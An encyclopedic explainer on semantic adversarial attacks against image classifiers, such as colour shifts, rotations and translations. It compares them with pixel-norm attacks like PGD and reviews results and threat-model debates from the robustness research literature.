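# Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Image Classifiers

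## What an adversarial example is, and what makes one semantic

A semantic adversarial attack makes an image classifier fail by changing a picture in a way that leaves its subject recognisable to people. The change may be a shift of colour, a rotation, harsher light, fog or another camera angle, and the attacker searches the possible versions for one that the classifier gets wrong. Semantic attacks are part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models and defences against them. Most research in that field is about attacks that spread faint noise over the pixels, and research on semantic attacks takes its vocabulary, measures and much of its method from that work.

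### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

A classifier is a model that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Its input is a row of numbers, normally three per pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score z_j for each label j. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of label j is e^(z_j) divided by the sum of e^(z_k) over all labels k. The classifier outputs the label with the highest probability.

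The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's internal weights and moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. For each colour value in the image, that gradient gives how fast the loss changes as that value increases.

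Two image collections and one model come up throughout this literature. CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs from the web, usually used in a version with 1,000 classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on images paired with their captions and classifies a picture by finding the label text that matches it best.

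### The pixel-norm attack

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they had chosen. Changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, label several unrelated pictures "ostrich".

Later work mostly turns the question round. It fixes how large the change may be and asks how much damage fits inside that limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem the form that most researchers now use:

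maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss, and δ the change, with one entry for every number in the image. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the budget. This kind of attack, called a pixel-norm attack, can alter every pixel as long as ‖δ‖ stays within the budget.

Two norms are most common. The maximum norm, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Two changes with similar Euclidean norms can have very different maximum norms. For example, raising each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 gives a maximum norm of 8 and a Euclidean norm of about 443. Turning one pixel from black to white gives nearly the same Euclidean norm, about 442, but a maximum norm of 255.

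The standard method for the maximisation is projected gradient descent (PGD), though it is strictly an ascent because the attacker is increasing the loss. With the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues, a budget of 8 in the maximum norm and a step size α of 2, it runs as follows.

1. Start at a random point within the budget. A colour value that was 120 in the original might begin at 117.
2. Run the model on this image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
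3. Keep only the sign of each gradient entry, and move each value by 2 in that direction. If the entry for our value is positive, 117 becomes 119.
4. Project: pull back any value that has left the allowed band. Our value may lie between 112 and 128, so if later steps carry it to 129, it returns to 128.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check whether the label has changed.

The update is x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))), where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the image and Π is the projection. The fast gradient sign method takes less computation because it uses a single step of size ε.

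PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for a handful of images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. This remains unproven, and they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist.

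### What the attacker knows, and how to score the result

PGD uses the model's gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST considers it useful for testing a system against the worst case.

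An attacker without access to the model's gradient can query the model many times and adjust the image based on its outputs. This search is slower when the model returns only a label instead of probabilities. The attacker can also build an adversarial example on a different model and hope that it fools the target. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines this transferability as the ability of adversarial examples built for one model to mislead others with different architectures and training data. When Szegedy and colleagues tested adversarial examples across six small classifiers of handwritten digits, the error rates on models the examples were not built for ranged from 2% to 87%. To improve the odds of transfer, an attacker may first train a substitute model to imitate the target's outputs, as Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) describe in *Advances in adversarial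 attacks and defenses in computer vision*.

An attack can also be untargeted, meaning it succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, or targeted, meaning it must produce one particular label, such as "yield sign" for a picture of a stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder.

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker's search. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct images that the attack turns into errors. For example, Mądry and colleagues strengthened a CIFAR-10 network by adversarial training, which means training it on attacked versions of its training images. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% after twenty steps of PGD, so the attack success rate was about 48%.

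The choice of denominator affects the rate, which would have been 54% if they had counted every test image, including those the network already got wrong. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for human evaluation of adversarial images, leaves out images that the model misclassified from the start, since an attacker could otherwise claim a success without changing anything. The formula in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) does count every image, but those images are generated from scratch from text prompts, so there is no original that the model could have classified correctly.

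Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack. The same network scored 56.1% against the one-step method, and 86.0% against PGD images that the researchers had built on an ordinarily trained copy. A reported accuracy is therefore an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. Researchers have trained more robust networks since this one was made in 2017, but their reported accuracies are upper bounds too.

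### From a small change to the same meaning

A small norm is a stand-in. What the attacker really needs is that people still see the original subject, and a tiny change almost guarantees it. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, dropped the stand-in and wrote the requirement down directly. Let Ω be human vision and F the classifier. Given an image x, the attacker must

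find x* such that Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x)

A person sees the same thing in x* as in x, but the model labels the two differently. The size of the change does not matter. The researchers' own experiment shifted the colours of a whole picture at once, so nearly every pixel value could change by a large amount.

Hosseini and Poovendran add that a clean photograph which the model already misclassifies is an adversarial example with zero perturbation. That fits the spirit of the definition, though not its letter, which compares the model's two answers, and it is exactly the case that Fazlija and colleagues exclude. The bigger difficulty is Ω. Nobody can write human vision as a function and hand it to a search algorithm. In practice an attacker picks a family of changes that ought to preserve the label and searches only within it:

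find θ in Θ such that F(T(x; θ)) ≠ y

T is the semantic transformation, θ its parameters, and Θ the range allowed for θ. For a rotation, θ is one angle. For a colour shift, it is two numbers, one for hue and one for saturation. For a change of viewpoint, it is the position and direction of the camera, and T may be a renderer, a program that computes an image from a description of objects, lights and camera. Taking y as the correct label also means that an unchanged image does not count as adversarial, provided the search starts from images the model classifies correctly.

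The pixel-norm attack is the special case in which T adds θ to the image and Θ contains every change within the budget. The attacker can therefore use the same methods to maximise L(T(x; θ), y) over Θ. If T is differentiable, the chain rule converts the gradient with respect to the pixels into a gradient with respect to θ, so PGD can optimise an angle or a fog density, projecting θ back into Θ after each step. If T is not differentiable, or the attacker sees only labels, trying values at random or on a grid may be enough, since θ often has two or three entries, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

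Θ must now ensure, as the budget did before, that altered images keep their original labels. If the images are handwritten digits and Θ includes a half turn, the search will turn a 6 into a 9, and the attack will be counted as successful when the classifier correctly labels the image "9". If Θ is too narrow, the search will miss real failures. Any result for a semantic attack therefore applies to one particular Θ, and it is valid only if people still read the altered images as they read the originals.

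### Searching for the errors that matter

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, proposed a similar search for a different reason. They were concerned with systems in which the classifier is one component, such as cars. They argued that most adversarial changes ignore the setting in which the network operates, where many wrong labels do no harm. They wanted analysts to prioritize changes that could arise naturally in the application, without disregarding arbitrary pixel changes, which remain a legitimate security concern.

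Their example is an automatic emergency brake. A classifier reports obstacles in camera images, and a controller brakes. The car must always stay at least 2 metres from the obstacle ahead. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 different values, far too many to search, so they varied only how far ahead another vehicle is, how far it sits to the side, and how bright the image is.

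They narrowed the search further by analysing the braking system twice without running the network, first assuming that the classifier is always right and then that it is always wrong. The classifier's answer decides the outcome only in situations that are safe under the first assumption and unsafe under the second, so only those situations are worth searching for errors. Sampling images across the three-number space, they found that Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, misclassified one scene with a vehicle too distant to be a hazard and another with a vehicle slightly on the wrong side of the road. A plain success rate would count these errors equally, although only the second vehicle was near enough that the car might break the 2-metre rule.

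The same paper gave early evidence that retraining a network on misclassified images may not fully fix it. In a driving simulator, a small network that detected cows on the road reached 95% accuracy on its test set, but the researchers found orientations, positions and colours of the obstacle that led to a collision. After they added misclassified images to the training set and retrained the network, its accuracy on the validation images was about 92%. The car still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed because the system detected it sooner.

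A second remedy is a loss that penalizes only confident mistakes. In one setting, the network correctly classified 89% of the previously misclassified images but only 50% of the ordinary test images. The 89% overstates the benefit, because the network's log-loss was about 0.7 on both sets, which is what a model gets by giving two labels equal probability. The paper calls the result very preliminary. All these networks are old and the cow detector was tiny, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

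The meaning of "semantic" has shifted. Hosseini and Poovendran use the word for what a picture shows a viewer, while Dreossi and colleagues also use it for an error's consequences for the system around the classifier. The search Dreossi and colleagues use does not need a starting photograph, since each setting of the parameters produces a new scene whose correct label is known in advance.

### Neighbouring terms

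An unrestricted adversarial example can be any image that fools the model, as long as people still see the right label. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest on these terms in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Defenders submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or nothing, and attackers may send it any image. An attacker wins if all the human judges agree on the label and the model confidently gives the other one. A photograph of a strangely built bicycle would qualify if the model confidently called it a bird, even though no original image was changed by a transformation T with parameters θ. That photograph is unrestricted but not semantic, whereas a fogged photograph that fools the model is both.

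Authors use the word inconsistently. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) applies "unrestricted" to changes of colour, rotation or style, which are semantic transformations. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires the image to keep the original's meaning. Fazlija and colleagues go further and require that viewers not rate the image as noticeably more modified than a real one. An image of a bright green dog would fail this condition, even though viewers would still recognise the dog.

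In a physical-world attack, the attacker alters the object or its surroundings before the camera records them, without touching the image file. One dataset that *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* draws on contains 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words on printed or handwritten labels. The term describes how the change reaches the model, so it can overlap with the others. For example, pointing a coloured lamp at the object would be both a physical and a semantic attack.

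To test a classifier on random image corruptions, a tester adds noise, blur or fog at a preset strength and measures the average damage, whereas an attacker looks for the worst setting in the allowed range. The difference in damage can be very large. Szegedy and colleagues covered handwritten digits with random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. It got none right on adversarial examples with about one-sixteenth as much distortion.

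## How meaning-preserving changes differ from small pixel changes

A pixel-norm attack searches the images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, while a semantic attack searches the images T(x; θ) with θ in Θ. The two sets overlap, since both normally contain the original image and a very slightly brighter copy, but each also contains images that the other lacks.

### Large in pixels, small to the eye

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet classifiers, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Researchers normally divide each value by 255 before measuring a change, so values run from 0 to 1. On this scale, common limits on the change to an ImageNet image are 4/255 (about 0.016) in the maximum norm and 3 in the Euclidean norm.

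Suppose an attacker adds 30/255 to every value in a photograph, and no value goes above 1. The photograph looks somewhat brighter but still shows the same thing. The maximum norm of the change is 30/255, or about 0.118, which is 7.5 times the budget of 4/255. The Euclidean norm is 0.118 × √150,528, or about 45.6, which is about 15 times the budget of 3. Even brightening by 2/255 slightly exceeds the Euclidean budget.

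Moving an edge has a similar effect. Suppose an image is black on the left half and white on the right, and it is shifted one pixel to the right, with the gap filled in black. One column of 224 pixels turns from white to black, so 672 of the 150,528 values change, each by 1. The maximum norm of the change is therefore 1, about 64 times the budget, and the Euclidean norm is √672, or about 25.9. If the image instead has black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, and the pattern continues at the border, the same shift flips every value. The Euclidean norm is then about 388, the largest possible distance between two images of this size, yet a viewer still sees the same stripes.

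The pixel-norm set contains images that no rotation or brightening can produce. With a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, each color value can independently take nine levels, from four steps down to four steps up. If no value is too close to black or white, the set contains 9^150,528 images, a number with more than 143,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like the original with a faint speckle.

### Few parameters and smooth changes

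In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let the attacker choose three numbers: a rotation angle of up to 30 degrees and a horizontal and a vertical shift of up to about 10% of the image. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 combinations, few enough to test them all on a classifier.

Fewer parameters also restrict the attacker. An attacker who can rotate and shift an image will find at least as many errors as one who can only rotate it, if both search exhaustively.

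Semantic changes are also smooth, meaning that neighbouring pixels change in similar ways. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that this smoothness lets them evade defences that clean an image before classifying it. A simple denoising filter replaces each value with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. If the attacker adds and subtracts 4 in a checkerboard pattern, each block contains five changes of one sign and four of the other, so the filter shrinks the change from 4 to about 0.4. But if the attacker adds 30 to every value, the filter leaves a change of 30.

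Hosseini and Poovendran did not run a denoising filter on their colour-shifted images, so the claim rests on reasoning like this. A defender could also choose a preprocessing step to counter a specific change. For example, rescaling every image to the same average brightness would undo a uniform brightening but not a rotation.

### Small in pixels, different to the eye

Pixel distance can also mislead in the other direction, because a small change may alter what a picture shows. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges or corners. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied such changes systematically. They called the result an invariance adversarial example. With F for the classifier and Ω for human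 vision, it is an image x* such that

F(x*) = F(x), Ω(x*) ≠ Ω(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

This reverses the usual adversarial example: people see something else, and the classifier sticks to its old answer, which is now wrong.

The researchers worked with MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. Their program took a test digit, searched the training images of other digits, rotated and shifted each slightly to line it up, and used the closest match to build the altered image. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, within the same limit on changes. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

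With a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, 37% and 88% did. These budgets are far larger than those for ImageNet, but defenders had claimed robustness at this size. One network had been mathematically proven to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images, it returned the original label 96% of the time, in line with the proof. Its label matched the human labellers' on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when people now see a different digit.

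Training against pixel noise made the problem worse. On images altered within a budget of 0.3 that people now labelled differently, an ordinary network agreed with the people's new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with that budget never did. The image sets were small and the networks date from 2020 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about current classifiers.

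For photographs, the evidence that a small change can alter the label is weaker. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Both distances are more than six times the usual budget of 3, so these examples do not show that the label can change within that budget. Tramèr and colleagues also cite work in which maximum-norm changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images, but this is about three times the 8/255 budget that Mądry and colleagues used. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks trained to be robust to find low-norm changes that strongly altered which category of object people saw. Changes found with ordinary networks did not have this effect.

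The goldfinch example shows why choosing a different budget cannot solve the problem. Brightening the photograph by 30/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 45.6 from the original, while swapping in the pineapple moves it only 19, so any Euclidean budget that allows the harmless change also allows the swap. A classifier trained with a budget below 19 may still fail on the brighter goldfinch, and one successfully trained with a budget above 45.6 will call the pineapple a goldfinch. This part of the argument does not depend on which network is used.

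### Why no formula sets the limit

A distance measure would avoid this problem if it always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could label any new image correctly by finding the nearest image with a known label.

Researchers therefore use approximations of perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, which passes two images through a neural network and compares the internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses LPIPS in place of a pixel norm, on the grounds that nobody can compute the true perceptual distance efficiently. But an attacker can fool LPIPS too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) presents pairs of images that LPIPS rates as close but people see as different,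 and pairs that look alike but LPIPS rates as far apart.

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes another option, putting human judgements inside the search. The search converged in a few rounds, but it needs people's time for every attack. For most semantic attacks, researchers instead choose Θ by hand. For example, Engstrom and colleagues kept their rotations and shifts "relatively small" so that the images would still look like the originals.

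### Average error and worst-case error

For a fixed Θ, the average error is the probability that the classifier gets T(x; θ) wrong when θ is drawn at random from Θ. The worst-case error is the fraction of images for which at least one θ in Θ makes the classifier wrong. It is at least as high as the average error and can be much higher. If a classifier failed on 8 of the 775 rotations and shifts of every test image, its average error would be about 1% and its worst-case error 100%.

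Engstrom and colleagues measured both, along with an attacker who tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. The table gives the accuracy of their ordinarily trained networks.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 settings | 2.8% | 31.4% |

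These networks are from 2017, so the table illustrates the gap between the measures and does not describe current models. If every CIFAR-10 image had failed at the average rate, ten independent tries would have reduced accuracy to under 1%. The measured 20.1% is higher because some images are much easier to break than others. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed at only a few settings, while a significant share failed at 20% of them or more.

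Cameras tilt and objects sit off-centre, so rotated or shifted pictures often occur without an attacker, whereas a carefully computed pattern of noise is very unlikely to arise by chance. For this reason, Engstrom and colleagues argued that robustness should also concern people outside security.

For reliability, the main figure is the average error, weighted by how often each condition occurs. A car's camera meets light mist more often than dense fog, so a plain average over all fog densities would give the wrong failure rate in use. For security, the main figure is the worst case, because the attacker chooses θ. The attacker's limits also matter, and one who can try only ten settings before being noticed is closer to the third row of the table than to the fourth.

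Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that worst-case testing is also useful for assessing reliability. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random conditions. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. A determined attacker may find the failure. If a strong attacker cannot make the system fail, that is strong evidence that random conditions will not either.

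The average is much easier to measure than the worst case. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate the average, but the exact worst case usually can't be found. With three parameters, a fine grid comes close, although it may miss a worse setting between two grid points.

### Which attackers are realistic

An influential argument against relying on small pixel changes concerns the attacker's motive. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers that presented defences against such changes as security work. Nearly all of them assumed that the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only within a norm budget. To find out who would attack under those rules, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit and looked for a real example of each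 type.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image, with any changes that keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that seems genuine to people | Getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera and guards |
| Any input that carries the required content | Image spam, which still has to show the advertisement |
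| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People who watch a pirated boxing match do not mind an odd crop or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to hide these changes. A semantic attack on a given photograph falls into the same category, because its changes can be visible as long as they preserve the meaning. Gilmer and colleagues considered this the most restricted type of attacker that was still easy to justify.

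"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also compared each proposed attack with simpler ways to get the same result. The standard example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because wind knocks them down too. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can buy a clear spray meant to make the number plate overexpose in photographs.

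Another of their objections concerns attackers who change nothing and hope for an image that the classifier already gets wrong. Many defences make this easier because they lower accuracy on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 7.4% of unaltered test images, while the version trained against pixel noise misclassified 19.8%.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested an adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which was the best defence on MNIST at the time. When they left each digit alone and changed the background pixels without limit, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the image also worked well, and half of these attacks needed no more than six tries. The attacker needed no access to the network's internals.

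Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He argued that the share of ordinary images a classifier gets wrong is a poor guide to security, because attackers care whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Small-norm attacks produce such errors. He thought researchers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect attackers to be present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended small-norm research as basic science that might help security later.

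Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that norm budgets do not match real threats well, but defended them as a precisely defined problem on which researchers can measure progress. They added that a classifier that fails against small-norm changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly call the norm budget a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, and report that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

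A classifier must resist faint noise to withstand an attacker who may make any change that preserves the content, because adding such noise is one of those changes. This does not hold for an attacker limited to a single semantic transformation, such as rotation. Neither set of permitted images contains the other, so a classifier could fail on noise and still withstand every permitted rotation. Conversely, training against pixel noise gives little protection against rotations and shifts. Gilmer and colleagues pointed to this weak carry-over in 2018, noting that researchers had adopted norm-bounded perturbations as a toy problem in the hope that its solutions would generalise.

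Evidence about what real attackers do is thin and mostly comes from other fields. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues worked with industry and found no real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the point for network intrusion detection software, without a new search for cases. Attackers rarely publish their methods, so failing to find such an attacker is weak evidence that none exists.

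Semantic attacks do better on this test because many of them need no gradients. Anyone who can submit ten tilted copies of a picture can carry out the ten-try attack on Engstrom's networks. But Gilmer's question about simpler options also applies to semantic attacks. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign doesn't need to compute the ideal fog any more than the ideal noise. The stronger reason to search for worst-case fog is therefore reliability, since fog occurs without an attacker.

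## Colour shifts, rotations and translations

Recolouring a whole picture, rotating it and moving it sideways are among the simplest semantic attacks. Each has only two or three parameters, and an attacker can find effective values by trial and error, without access to the classifier's internals. Later researchers replaced these parameters with smooth fields that move each pixel or alter each colour by a slightly different amount.

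### Shifting every hue by the same amount

When people name an unfamiliar object, they rely more on its shape than on its size, texture or colour. Psychologists call this shape bias. Hosseini and Poovendran reasoned that people should still recognise a truck in the wrong colours, as long as its outline and shading are unchanged.

To change colour separately from shape, they converted each image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, running from 0 (red) through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta to 1, which is red again. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid version of the colour. Value is the largest of the three original numbers and stands for brightness. The attack adds one amount, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to every saturation:

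H* = (H + δ_H) mod 1

S* = S + δ_S, cut off at 0 and 1

V* = V

The "mod 1" sends any hue that passes 1 back round to 0, because the wheel is a circle.

A brownish-orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 100 and 50 has a hue of about 0.06, a saturation of 0.75 and a value of 200. Adding 0.5 to the hue and 0.1 to the saturation changes the red, green and blue values to roughly 30, 143 and 200, a strong blue. The red channel drops by 170, about 21 times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8.

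The search runs for up to 1,000 trials, numbered i = 0 to 999.

1. Draw δ_H at random from the whole colour wheel.
2. Draw δ_S at random between −i/1000 and i/1000.
3. Recolour the image and submit it to the classifier.
4. Stop as soon as the label changes, and otherwise go on to the next trial.

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack changes only the hue in its first trial. By trial 100 the saturation can shift by up to 0.1, and by the last trial it can shift almost all the way to grey or to full colour. They widened the range gradually because large saturation shifts make a picture look washed out or garish. The attack uses only the model's predicted label, and it does not use the results of failed trials to choose later ones.

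They tested three CIFAR-10 networks, two of them versions of VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. The success rates in the last column can be calculated from the two accuracies.

| Network | Unaltered images | After the colour search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 93.6% | 5.7% | about 94% |
| Network of Mądry and colleagues, trained against pixel noise | 87.3% | 8.4% | about 90% |
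| VGG16, also trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% | about 23% |

More than 14% of the images fooled the ordinary VGG16 on the first trial. A targeted version of the attack, which must produce one particular wrong label, succeeded 35.4% of the time, so the search could make the model assign an average image to about three of the nine wrong classes.

Training against pixel noise barely helped against colour shifts. Training on randomly recoloured images helped much more, but reduced accuracy on unmodified images by 3.7 points. Hosseini and Poovendran expected other semantic changes to fool the retrained network, and did not claim that it had learned to ignore colour in general.

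The main weakness of the experiment is that the hue can shift to any point on the colour wheel. This is fairly safe for CIFAR-10, since people can still name a truck or a frog in almost any colour, but less safe for ImageNet, where "lemon" and "orange" are separate classes. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, objected that such attacks produce green skies and purple fields of grass. That objection concerns realism, whereas Hosseini and Poovendran's definition requires only that people recognise the object. They show sample images as evidence that people do, but did not test this with viewers.

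Perceived brightness can also change when V is fixed. Pure yellow (255, 255, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) have the same V, but yellow looks much lighter. Adding 0.5 to the hue of an image of a yellow flower on a blue background turns the flower blue and the background yellow, so the light and dark areas swap.

Hosseini and Poovendran had also claimed, without testing it, that smooth colour changes survive filters that clean an image before classification. In *ColorFool*, Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro (2019) tested this on their own version of the attack. Their three filters rounded the colour values more coarsely, replaced each value with the median of its neighbourhood, or applied JPEG compression. Even against the most effective filter, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time on every dataset and classifier. By contrast, the filters restored the correct classification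 for around 70% of images from two attacks that look for the smallest pixel change.

### Rotating and moving the picture

Engstrom and colleagues turned each image by an angle φ about its centre and then moved it by δu pixels horizontally and δv vertically. A pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre, goes to

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + δu

v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + δv

Rotating a 299 by 299 ImageNet picture by 30 degrees moves the pixel 100 places to the right of the centre to (86.6, 50), measured from the centre. A horizontal shift of 24 pixels then moves it to (110.6, 50). There is no pixel at 110.6, so the program uses bilinear interpolation, which computes each colour in the new image as a weighted average of the four nearest pixels in the old one. It fills the empty corners with black.

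Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image size, which is 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. Both the rotation and the interpolation are differentiable, so an attacker with access to the model's gradient can run projected gradient descent on the angle φ and the shifts δu and δv. They compared 200 steps of this attack with two searches that use only the model's outputs. One tries ten random settings and keeps the one on which the model does worst, and the other tries all 775 settings on a grid.

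| Search on ImageNet | Accuracy | Approximate attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.96% | – |
| Gradient, 200 steps | 63.12% | 16.9% |
| Worst of ten random settings | 47.83% | 37.0% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 31.42% | 58.6% |

The success rate is the drop in accuracy divided by 75.96%. This is exact for the grid search, because the grid includes the unaltered picture. It is approximate for the other two searches, because a picture that was misclassified at first may be classified correctly at the settings tried.

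The gradient search, which had full access to the model, did worst. On ImageNet, a single random setting left accuracy at 63.39%, and 200 gradient steps lowered it almost no further. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search left accuracy at 62.69%, slightly higher than the 60.93% left by one random setting.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than translations did. With the grid restricted to rotations, accuracy fell to 44.98% on ImageNet and 24.71% on CIFAR-10. With translations alone, it fell to 60.42% on ImageNet and 66.17% on CIFAR-10. The two attacks reinforce each other, since the full grid reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 2.80%.

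Hosseini and Poovendran thought rotated pictures might look unnatural because of their black borders, and the borders might also confuse the network. Engstrom and colleagues tested whether lost content or black borders explained the errors. They placed each picture on a larger black canvas before rotating it, so that no part was cut off, and trained networks on pictures in that format. The grid then lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%, a larger drop than without the canvas. They also filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. In that comparison, the CIFAR-10 network scored 5.37% with mirrored corners and 8.08% with black ones. Neither lost content nor black corners can therefore account for most of the errors.

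### Why the gradient search fails

Projected gradient descent works well on pixel noise, where Mądry and colleagues found that different starting points lead to loss peaks of similar height. But when Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against rotation angle and horizontal shift, they found many separate peaks, most of them low. A search that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, which is often too low to change the label, even if a much higher one lies a few degrees away. MNIST's handwritten digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction to follow.

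The rotation angles that fool a classifier are scattered too. The classifier may mislabel an image at one angle, label it correctly at the next few and mislabel it again further on, so a correct label at 10 degrees is weak evidence that the label will be correct at 14.

The small number of parameters probably makes the uneven loss surface harder for gradient-based attacks to search. When an attack can change thousands of colour values independently, some change will usually still increase the loss, but with only three parameters the search can more easily get stuck at a local maximum. Engstrom and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it separately.

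The low dimension also lets an attacker search a grid of settings exhaustively instead of following the gradient. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and on a set of photographed house numbers, and the grid again found more errors than the gradient. A grid of 7,500 settings lowered accuracy only slightly more than one of 775. The accuracy of their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which differs from the earlier one, fell from 92.11% to 9.52% under the 775-setting grid, so the exact figure varies between networks.

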